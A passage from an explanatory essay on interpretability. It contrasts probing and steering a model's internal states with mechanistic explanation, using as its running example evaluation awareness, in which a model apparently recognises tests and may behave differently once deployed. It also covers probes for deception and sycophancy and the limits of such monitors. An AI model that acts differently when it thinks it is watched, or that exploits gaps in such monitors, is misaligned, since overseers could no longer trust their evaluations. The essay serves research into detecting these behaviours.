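# Measuring a neural network's internal states or explaining its mechanisms: two agendas in interpretability research

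## What is the difference between measuring a model's internal states and explaining how it works?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which people look inside neural networks, the trained programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what they have learned and why they behave as they do. The field exists because nobody writes these programs line by line. Engineers choose a large body of data and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone with access to a network can inspect these numbers, but it is harder to understand what they do.

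Interpretability researchers tend to follow one of two agendas. Those with a measurement agenda want to detect whether a particular state is present in a network right now, and perhaps to turn that state up or down. Those with an explanation agenda want to know, step by step and in terms a person can follow, how the network gets from its input to its output. A measurement can be useful without an explanation, just as a doctor can act on a thermometer reading that shows a fever but doesn't explain how an infection causes one.

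These labels are only descriptive. Researchers also call measurement work "pragmatic", "concept-based" or "top-down", and explanation work "ambitious" or "reverse-engineering". The field's best-known name, "mechanistic interpretability", sometimes refers to one agenda and sometimes to both.

### What there is to look at

A language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that the list for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's list separately, often adding stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities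 for the next token.

The convenient thing about this architecture, the transformer, is that its components add. Each one reads the running list for a token and adds its own output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update at layer ℓ is:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

So the list at any depth equals the token's original list plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the list of numbers for one token at one layer an activation. Since the total is a sum, a researcher can work out what each component contributed. A researcher can also overwrite part of the total during a run and see how the output changes, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain.

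Each number in the list belongs to one neuron. A few neurons have their own meaning, but most respond to several concepts with no apparent connection, so researchers now hypothesize that a concept corresponds to a direction. An activation with 4,000 numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed arrow in the same space. How far the activation points along the direction can track how strongly the concept is present. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for this. In a toy network with two dimensions, if the activation is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding the direction to the activation gives (2.6, 1.8), which raises the score to 3. Much of the measurement agenda relies on reading these scores and on changing them, which is called steering.

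A network can also store more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition, and it would explain why single neurons seem to respond to several concepts. Barez and colleagues treat both superposition and the idea that concepts are directions as hypotheses. Simple classifiers can read many concepts out of many models, and steering along a single direction often changes behaviour in the expected way, which supports the idea of directions. But researchers have also found evidence against the two hypotheses. Networks lay out some concepts along curves or across several dimensions, and neurons can take on several meanings even when there is room for each concept to have its own. Directions are a good approximation for some concepts, but researchers don't have a list of which ones.

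### Does the model take this for a test?

The example throughout will be whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers test a model before they release it, and the tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. A model that recognises a test may behave differently after release. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. When we say that a model "believes" it is in a test, we mean only that a state inside the network tracks the difference between tests and real use, and can affect what the model does.

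The easiest way to check whether a model recognizes an evaluation is to read what it writes while it reasons, but this is a poor guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the detection rate rose from 12.5% in the older version to 45.5% in the newer one. The rate at which the models mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model recognized evaluations less often.

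Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) give an example of measurement in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen state from a model's activations. To do this, they took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in their framing, "You are talking to a real user" against "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and averaged the differences between the activations to get a direction. They then used the probe to score new prompts, which were either real users' messages or questions from an honesty benchmark. Accuracy on this kind of task is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user message, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best layer in each of the six models scored above 0.7, but several layers, especially in the Olmo models, scored below chance.

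Heidari and colleagues took their main reading at the last token of the prompt. Researchers can also take a reading at every token, as Singh and Chaudhary (2026) did in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* before averaging the scores over the prompt. The measurement agenda therefore produces a number for each token at a chosen layer. If the probe works, researchers can tell from this number whether the state is present and roughly how strong it is, but not what in the prompt caused it or what the model then did with it.

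An explanation would have to supply both. Here is an invented example. The lettered answer options and the lack of any greeting caused certain attention heads in the early layers to write an "exam question" feature into the residual stream. A later MLP combined that feature with one for dangerous requests. The result strengthened the tendency to refuse, and without it the model would have answered. Nobody seems to have produced such an explanation for evaluation awareness, and Singh and Chaudhary write that the mechanisms by which models detect evaluation are unknown. Researchers have produced only fragments of an explanation.

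Some partial explanations concern causes in the prompt. Singh and Chaudhary used integrated gradients, a technique that divides the credit for an output among the input tokens, on two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. In the smaller model, the top 5% of tokens, mostly things like multiple-choice delimiters, carried about 70% of the signal for an "evaluation" verdict. In the larger model, the top 5% carried about 45%. These results show what the models reacted to, but not what happened between the prompt and the verdict. Other partial explanations concern location within the network. Across 35 models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the most accurate probe a little before the midpoint, at a median relative depth of 0.46. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua tried to find when the belief formed. They restarted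 a model's written reasoning 50 times from each of seven points and counted how often it went on to mention a test. In one example, even early restarts often led to a mention. In another, restarts rarely did, and no earlier sentence seemed responsible. They present this work as unfinished.

How the belief leads to the answer is just as unclear. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's score on each prompt with how far the model's output showed awareness of a test, and found almost no relation, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model and at every layer. Yet when they steered four of the models towards the "evaluation" end of the direction, signs of this awareness became more common. So the direction can influence what a model writes, but the score on a given prompt hardly predicts whether it will and doesn't describe the mechanism involved.

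The two agendas also have different standards for success. A measuring instrument has to be accurate, and checking its accuracy requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether the state is present. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only crude cues such as prompt length, which rules out some ways a probe could score well without detecting the state. But labels such as "this came from a benchmark" record only a prompt's source, and a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this problem by training a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. With the symbol as the label, none of the ten probes they tried was reliable, and neither were two other kinds of tool for reading internal states. An explanation,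 by contrast, has to match the steps the network actually takes, and it can get those steps wrong even if it predicts every output correctly.

### Roles for components, or components for roles

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an agenda-setting paper by researchers from across the field, based on where the search starts. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the network's components, propose what each one does, and test the proposal. In what they call concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a role and look for the components that fill it. The evaluation-awareness probe is a clear example of the second approach, because its developers already had the concept of a test in mind and looked for something in the activations that corresponds to it.

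A search that begins with a role can only find roles that someone has thought of, whereas one that begins with components might turn up something nobody was looking for. But researchers who start with components have to decide what the parts are and deal with a vast number of them, most of them irrelevant to any particular worry. The most popular tool for identifying the parts in recent years is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It needs no list of concepts in advance.

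Sharkey and colleagues count both directions of search as mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reserve the term for work that produces explanations meeting four conditions. They say this definition separates mechanistic interpretability from concept-based interpretability.

- **Model-level.** It concerns the neural network itself, and not the larger system around it, with its tools, prompting tricks and written reasoning. "It wrote that this looked like a test, so it behaved well" is a system-level explanation.
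- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network. "It becomes cautious when a prompt resembles an exam" may be an excellent rule of thumb, but it names nothing inside the model.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does a purpose ("it learned to spot tests because that paid off in training").
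- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. If certain attention heads supposedly carry the belief, then disabling them should remove it.

A probe score alone fails the causal condition. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, it is closer to a statistically relevant explanation, such as one that explains ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base the four conditions on a goal they call explanatory faithfulness, which is that an explanation's intermediate steps should match the model's intermediate activations layer by layer, as well as agreeing with its final output.

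Explanation research itself often falls short of this demanding standard. The ontic condition is particularly hard for SAEs to meet. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that their features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. If two dictionaries can both rewrite the same activations, it is unclear which features are the real ones. The requirement of no gaps is even harder to meet. Perhaps the most famous finding in the field concerns induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they attend to the "B" that followed an earlier "A", and so favour "B" as the next token. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, observe that even this finding does not qualify on the strictest reading, which requires a complete path from input to output, because it leaves out how the model recognised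 a repeating pattern and how it produced "B" after attending to the right place. Understandably, few researchers have adopted that reading, which would exclude most of the early work in the field.

### Where the two lines come from

Measuring internal states is the older agenda. Around 2016, several groups in language research began training small classifiers on the activations of neural networks to see whether the classifiers could recover grammatical categories or sentence length. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used such classifiers, which they called probes, to track how a network's representations change from layer to layer. Critics soon found that many probing studies lacked proper baselines. In some studies, a probe seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

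Research on explaining mechanisms began with vision networks. In a series of articles that started in March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI set out to describe these networks as features joined into circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation. In a short history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification and were then the dominant method in computer vision. In 2021 some of the same researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models and gave the term its first explicit definition. They compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

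Measuring internal states became a distinct research programme in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*. They described circuit research as bottom-up because it starts with neurons and their connections and works up to explaining behaviour. Their own top-down approach starts with a high-level concept such as honesty, looks for a corresponding pattern across a whole layer, and then reads or changes that pattern. They borrowed the contrast from cognitive neuroscience, where researchers have long disagreed over whether to study single cells or the activity of whole populations. The laboratories have since shifted their emphasis too. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk about a change of course at Google DeepMind, uses evaluation awareness in a Claude model as its first case study.

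Researchers have come to use the word "mechanistic" more loosely than its definition allows, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, including ordinary probing. The other two senses are cultural. The narrow one covers any work from a particular community with roots in AI safety, and the broad one covers all interpretability research. The narrow cultural sense describes a paper's authors rather than their methods, which is a good reason not to classify work by whether it is labeled mechanistic.

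### One set of tools, several jobs

A researcher measuring a model's internal states is satisfied with a detector that works, while one explaining the model wants an account of why it works. Both can use the same tools. Suppose researchers think that a model works out whether it is in a test at around layer 15. They can check this with a probe, since the belief should be hard to read before that layer and easy to read after it. Similarly, an SAE may turn up a feature that is active on test-like prompts, and a developer can use it as an alarm without asking what produces it. Barez and colleagues say that a plain probe shows only what can be decoded from the activations, and that it becomes part of a mechanistic analysis once researchers use its direction to intervene on the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a similar test for whether an activation really represents something. The activation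 must carry the information, the model must use that information, and researchers must be able to mislead the model by planting the information where it is false. A probe can establish the first condition, but the other two require experiments that change the activations.

Whether measurement or explanation is more useful depends on the safety task. Measurement seems better suited to detecting a bad state during use, which requires a quick and accurate reading. The choice is less clear for controlling a state. Barez and colleagues warn that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour doesn't necessarily let researchers control that behaviour, even when experiments have confirmed the mechanism. Being able to control a behaviour also doesn't imply that researchers have found its whole mechanism. For example, they have found a direction that turns refusals on and off, but other, unidentified structures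 may also be involved in refusing.

Diagnosis means looking for causes, and Singh and Chaudhary give a small example of how knowing them can help. They tried to stop models from classifying prompts as evaluations, either by rewriting the prompts to remove the telltale features or by steering. In the smaller Phi-3 model, where the classification depended on a few formatting tokens, rewriting changed it in 59.5% of cases and steering in 23.5%. In the larger model, the figures were 48% and 41%. The two models could have given similar probe readings and still needed different fixes. Some knowledge of the cause, much less detailed than a circuit, would have helped to choose between them.

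In principle, the best argument for the explanation agenda is that it could discover the unexpected. A probe needs a concept that somebody has already named, and Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. Assurance is the hardest of these jobs. A developer may want to claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability, or that it will behave safely in conditions that no test covered. Testing can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and Barez and colleagues list this among the cases where mechanistic analysis becomes necessary. They also say that such analyses are often incomplete, and a gap could undermine a claim of absence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that how good an explanation has to be depends on its use. A rough one may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but a guarantee about the model's behaviour needs a far more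 precise one.

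## How does a probe detect a state, and how can the same state be controlled?

The mathematics of a probe takes only a line or two. Most of the work is in choosing the examples, and a poor choice can spoil the probe before it is fitted. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) illustrate the steps in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They built probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then tried to steer the model with the same directions.

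### From a concept to a set of activations

A researcher first has to decide what counts as the state. Sycophancy might seem to mean agreeing with the user, but sometimes the user is right. Bajwa and Poesio counted a reply as sycophantic only if it endorsed a false claim. They put honest agreement with true claims in the opposite group, where it made up 29% of the examples, so that a probe which had only learned to spot agreement would get those wrong. (They did not go on to check how far their finished probes relied on agreement anyway.)

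The next step is to collect contrasting examples, in pairs that ideally differ only in the state. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio presented each of 306 true facts twice, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the assistant could still finish the sentence truthfully or falsely. The probed words were identical in both versions.

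Such neat pairs are not always possible. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, and found that its first attempts relied on particular words. So they had it invent situations before writing the messages. They also removed ambiguous cases, and used a word-counting classifier to find and remove examples in which a word like "trivial" revealed the stakes.

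The researcher then runs the model on the examples and saves its activations. A 50-token text yields 1,600 of them in a 32-layer model, one for each token at each layer, so the researcher has to choose which tokens and layer to use. In the deception pairs, the instruction contains the word "deceptive", and a probe given the instruction's tokens could succeed just by detecting that word. Bajwa and Poesio therefore used only the tokens of the shortened fact, 7 out of 56 in one example. To choose the layer, they fitted a quick probe at each of the 32 layers and compared the probes by cross-validation, which means fitting on four fifths of the training examples, scoring on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth has been scored. Deception was easiest to detect at layer 12, sycophancy at layer 19 and high stakes at layer 20. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex states take more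 layers to compute.

### Fitting the direction

There are two common ways to turn the saved activations into a direction. The simpler is to average the activations in each group and subtract:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean activation of the examples with the state and μ₀ the mean of those without it. The alternative is logistic regression, which learns a list of weights w and a single number b:

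score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores are close to 1 for examples with the state and close to 0 for the others, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

To see how the methods differ, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and we have recorded them for three prompts from real users and three from tests.

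| Prompt | Activation | Score along the mean difference | w·h for the logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Real 2 | (5, 3) | 5.4 | 1 |
| Real 3 | (9, 5) | 9.4 | 1 |
| Test 1 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 6 |
| Test 2 | (8, 7) | 10.4 | 6 |
| Test 3 | (12, 9) | 14.4 | 6 |

The real prompts average (5, 3) and the tests (8, 7), so the difference of means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The obvious threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores, at 7.9. A new prompt with activation (7, 6) scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.0, which is above the threshold, so this probe labels it a test.

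Logistic regression would give something like w = (−1, 2) and b = −3.5. With these weights, w·h is 1 for every real prompt and 6 for every test. For the new prompt it is 5, and sigmoid(5 − 3.5) is about 0.82, so this probe also classifies it as a test.

### Thresholds, errors and held-out data

A probe's true positive rate is the share it flags of the examples with the state, and its false positive rate is the share it flags of the examples without it. With the threshold at 7.9, the mean-difference probe flags two of the three tests and one of the three real prompts. No threshold classifies all six correctly. Lowering it to 6 catches Test 1, the missed test, but still flags the real prompt, while raising it to 10 removes that false alarm but still misses Test 1.

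AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that the probe ranks a random pair of one positive and one negative example correctly. The invented data contains nine pairs of a test prompt and a real prompt. The mean-difference probe ranks eight of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89, and the logistic probe ranks all nine correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

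AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but a monitor runs at a single threshold, often one that allows very few false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes messages, it detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tried as a monitor detected 55%.

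The best threshold for a probe depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Attacks are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms could produce far more false alarms than real detections.

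The last step is to test the probe on data it wasn't trained on, preferably data of a different kind. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes had a perfect AUROC on held-out facts from the same source, but the best of the five reached only 0.706 on role-playing dialogues in which a character had a reason to lie. The AUROC of their high-stakes probes fell by 0.20 to 0.28 between synthetic messages and real conversations. A good result on a different kind of data is much more reassuring, but the probe may still be detecting something that tends to accompany the state rather than the state itself.

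### One score for a long text

A probe that reads every token produces a list of scores, s₁ to sₙ, while a monitor usually needs a single verdict. The simplest options are to take the mean of the list or its maximum. An attention-weighted probe learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σ aⱼsⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The vector q is learned along with the rest of the probe, and the weights aⱼ always add up to 1.

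Suppose that ten tokens in a 1,000-token text contain a harmful request and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. A probe with a threshold of zero misses the request if it uses the mean score, which is −0.94, but catches it if it uses the maximum, which is 5. It also catches the request if attention gives each harmful token 50 times the weight of a harmless one, because the weighted mean is then about 1.0. But if the same ten tokens are in a 100,000-token text, the weighted mean drops to −0.97 and the probe misses the request, because the harmless tokens together have far more weight than the harmful ones.

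Kramár and colleagues faced this problem on a larger scale. Their long texts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained most of their probes only on short texts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum (two of the variants) | 0.0% | 44% and 82% |
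| Highest attention-weighted average over a short window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long texts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Unlike the mean, the maximum lets a single stray high score flag a text of a million tokens. Averaging over a sliding window of ten tokens is a compromise that prevents one odd token from deciding the result and keeps the rest of the text from hiding a short attack. Training on long texts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

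The window is not the right choice for every state. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean and attention-weighted probes did best at recognising high stakes, where the evidence is often spread over the whole conversation. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio got their best results by reading just the last token. The replies in their data followed a template, and a sycophantic reply usually differed from a candid one only in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

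### Changing the state

Once we have a direction v, we can push the activation along it while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α weakens the state. In the invented example, the prompt at (7, 6) scored 9.0. Subtracting 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8) moves its activation to (4, 2) and lowers its score to 4.0, well below the threshold of 7.9. The later layers then compute from an activation that looks like one from a real user. Anthropic used this kind of intervention to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

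Researchers make the change at one layer or a block of layers, and usually at many tokens. They also have to choose a unit for α. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that α = 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it, which would be a push of 5 in the example. Others express α as a fraction of the activation's length.

Steering adds the same amount whatever the activation was to begin with. Projection instead removes whatever the activation has along the direction:

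h′ = h − (v·h)v, with v scaled to length 1

For the prompt at (7, 6), this means subtracting 9.0 times (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.6, −1.2), with a score of zero. Zero isn't necessarily neutral, though. Real users' prompts in the example average 5.4, so a researcher who wants the model to treat a test like an ordinary request might do better to set the score to 5.4.

Projection can also leave the state readable along other directions. If we project all six prompts off the mean difference, the two groups land on exactly the same points and no probe can tell them apart. If we instead project them off the logistic probe's direction, which detected tests perfectly, another probe can still rank them with an AUROC of 0.78. Researchers who want to erase a concept therefore often remove several directions, or calculate and remove every direction a linear classifier could use.

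### Why the best detector can be a poor control

Something similar happens with steering. Within each group in the invented data, the activations are spread out along the line (4, 2). This could be because longer prompts raise both numbers, the first twice as fast as the second, whether or not the prompt is a test. The logistic direction (−1, 2) cancels this effect exactly, since −1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 0, which is why it separates the groups so well. A detector should ignore prompt length, but steering along (−1, 2) also lowers the first number, whereas being a test raises it. If the model's behaviour responds only to movement along the mean difference, a push along the logistic direction has 45% of the effect of an equally large push along the mean difference.

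The same reasoning works in thousands of dimensions. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, which records how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Under standard assumptions (both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance), the best detecting direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. This helps a detector, but the average change in activations that comes with the state is still μ₁ − μ₀. Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and μ₁ − μ₀ point in the same direction only in special cases, such as when the unrelated variation is equally large in every direction.

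Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They replaced Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula gives the corrected direction. As λ grows, the result approaches the plain mean difference. For each λ, they measured how well the direction detected truthfulness or sentiment and how well it steered. To keep the comparison fair, they held side effects equal, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

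In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two often did better than either, but most of that advantage disappeared when the probing and steering texts were of the same kind. The general pattern therefore looks reliable, though not the exact position of the best steering direction.

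Adding the mean difference does not guarantee control either. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Google's small Gemma 2-2B model about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The activations separated invented names from real ones perfectly. Yet when they added the mean difference, the model made up more answers instead of fewer. They trace the failure to a mechanism later in the network that copies the name into the answer and overwhelms the signal that the name is unfamiliar. Refusals depended on another direction, almost at right angles to those that detected fake names. In the same model, though, a single direction both detected and switched off an unwanted style of formatting. The researchers could not predict which behaviours they could steer from the angle between the detecting and controlling directions.

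Bajwa and Poesio's results are also mixed. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was best for detection and the mean difference was best for steering, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy. The reversal may be an artefact of how they averaged over tokens, since they never tried steering with their best sycophancy detector. The best layers for detection and steering also differed. High stakes were easiest to detect at layer 20, but steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10, perhaps because the model has already used the information by layer 20.

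How much control steering appears to give also depends on how control is measured. Bajwa and Poesio measured it in two ways. They asked the steered model whether a behaviour was present in a transcript, yes or no, and they had another model grade the replies it wrote under steering. On real conversations, adding the high-stakes direction shifted the yes-or-no answers a lot but hardly changed the replies. Researchers who looked only at the yes-or-no answers would have thought they had much more control than they did.

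### Too much steering

When a small push does nothing, a larger one may work, but it can also produce an activation unlike any the later layers have received. For example, adding 50 times (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (7, 6) gives (37, 46), which is far from every activation in the table. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that when activations drift out of their natural range in real models, the text becomes less fluent and starts to repeat itself. Yet *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself.

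Bajwa and Poesio's mean-difference vector for sycophancy shows how narrow the useful range of α can be. A judge model rated replies to arithmetic questions for coherence and sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. At α = 0.5, the replies were coherent, at 9.21, but no more sycophantic than before. At α = 1, sycophancy rose from about 1 to 9.42, while coherence fell to 4.17. At α = 2, coherence fell to the bottom of the scale and the replies were no longer sycophantic.

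Some steering methods limit the damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* rescales each steered activation to its original length. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steers only a few attention heads that affect style, and reports much less loss of coherence than from steering the whole residual stream.

### Persona vectors: one direction for three jobs

*Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), is the best-known attempt to use a single direction for both measurement and control. It focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given a plain-language description of a trait, a language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be helpful, and questions that might bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge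 model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers discard answers that didn't follow their instruction, then average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two kinds of instruction.

The first use is monitoring. Chen, Arditi and colleagues used prompts that brought out a trait to different degrees. The activations' scores along the vector correlated with how strongly the answers showed the trait at 0.75 to 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further on new data), and how far the activations shifted along the vector correlated with the trait in the finished model at 0.76 to 0.97.

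The second use is steering. Subtracting the vector while the model writes reduces the trait but also lowers scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper therefore proposes preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. If the training data push the model towards hallucination, for example, the added vector already supplies that push, which reduces the pressure to build the trait into the weights.

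Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the two approaches by teaching the Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting the vector afterwards brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%.

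The third use is screening training data before anyone trains on them. For each example, the researcher scores the answer in the dataset along the persona vector, then scores the answer that the model would have given to the same prompt, and subtracts:

projection difference = v·h(dataset answer) − v·h(model's own answer)

The subtraction matters because some prompts produce high scores whatever the answer is. A large positive difference means that training on the example would pull the model towards the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that the difference identified harmful examples, including some that a language-model filter had missed. *Concept Influence* (2026) directly tests the rankings produced by projection difference and rival methods by removing the highest-ranked examples, training again, and checking whether the trait gets weaker.

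Other groups have since reproduced the basic finding in other models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training and repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B. In OLMo-3, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour barely worked even at the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction) but could still steer the finished chat model, so evidently quite different directions can control the same trait.

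Steering does not strengthen every trait, however. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried 53 traits in two models. They could strengthen 28 of them in Qwen3-8B but only 18 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Most of the rest were traits like empathy and resourcefulness, which the models already showed so strongly that steering had little to add. Evil failed in gpt-oss-20b for a different reason. The model refused to write any evil answers, so there were no evil answers to average into a vector. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did work, so the standard method can fail to find a direction that exists.

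Preventative steering has had a more critical reception. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, extracted the vectors for sycophancy and hallucination with the original code and applied them in three models, including the two that Chen, Arditi and colleagues had used. They confirmed that the method barely changed MMLU scores and coherence, but found that it only partly suppressed the traits. Fine-tuning without steering raised trait scores to between 89 and 100, and with the strongest steering the scores still ranged from 28 to 95. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, whereas Chen, Arditi and colleagues steered at all layers in their follow-up, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

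Tang and colleagues also found that the vectors had an unintended effect on how often attempts to get harmful help from the models succeeded. In the smaller Qwen model, preventative steering against hallucination cut the success rate from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score only fell to 77. Much of the drop in successful attempts may come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. Steering against sycophancy in the Llama model instead raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. These are single runs, so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones are hard to explain that way, and they didn't show up in the MMLU or coherence scores.

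Preventative steering performs fairly well compared with other ways of keeping unwanted traits out during training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared it with several of them in nine training setups. On average, it did better than projecting the unwanted concept out of the activations during training. It did somewhat worse than their own technique, which supplies the trait through a small, removable set of extra weights instead of a fixed vector, though the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

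## What does a probe's reading prove?

Suppose a probe gives a prompt a high score, and its developers report that the model believes it is being tested. They are making four claims at once, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next:

- The activations contain enough information to decode whether a prompt is a test.
- The model represents the difference. It has learned to work out whether a prompt is a test, and doesn't merely pass along the words it received.
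- The model uses this information, so its answers would change if the information did.
- The information is about being tested, and not about something that usually accompanies tests, such as lettered answer options.

A good AUROC on held-out data supports the claim about decoding, and sometimes not even that.

### Decoding or memorising

A powerful probe can learn a task on its own instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and trained the probes on those. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have recognised each word and memorised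 its label. They call the random version a control task, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

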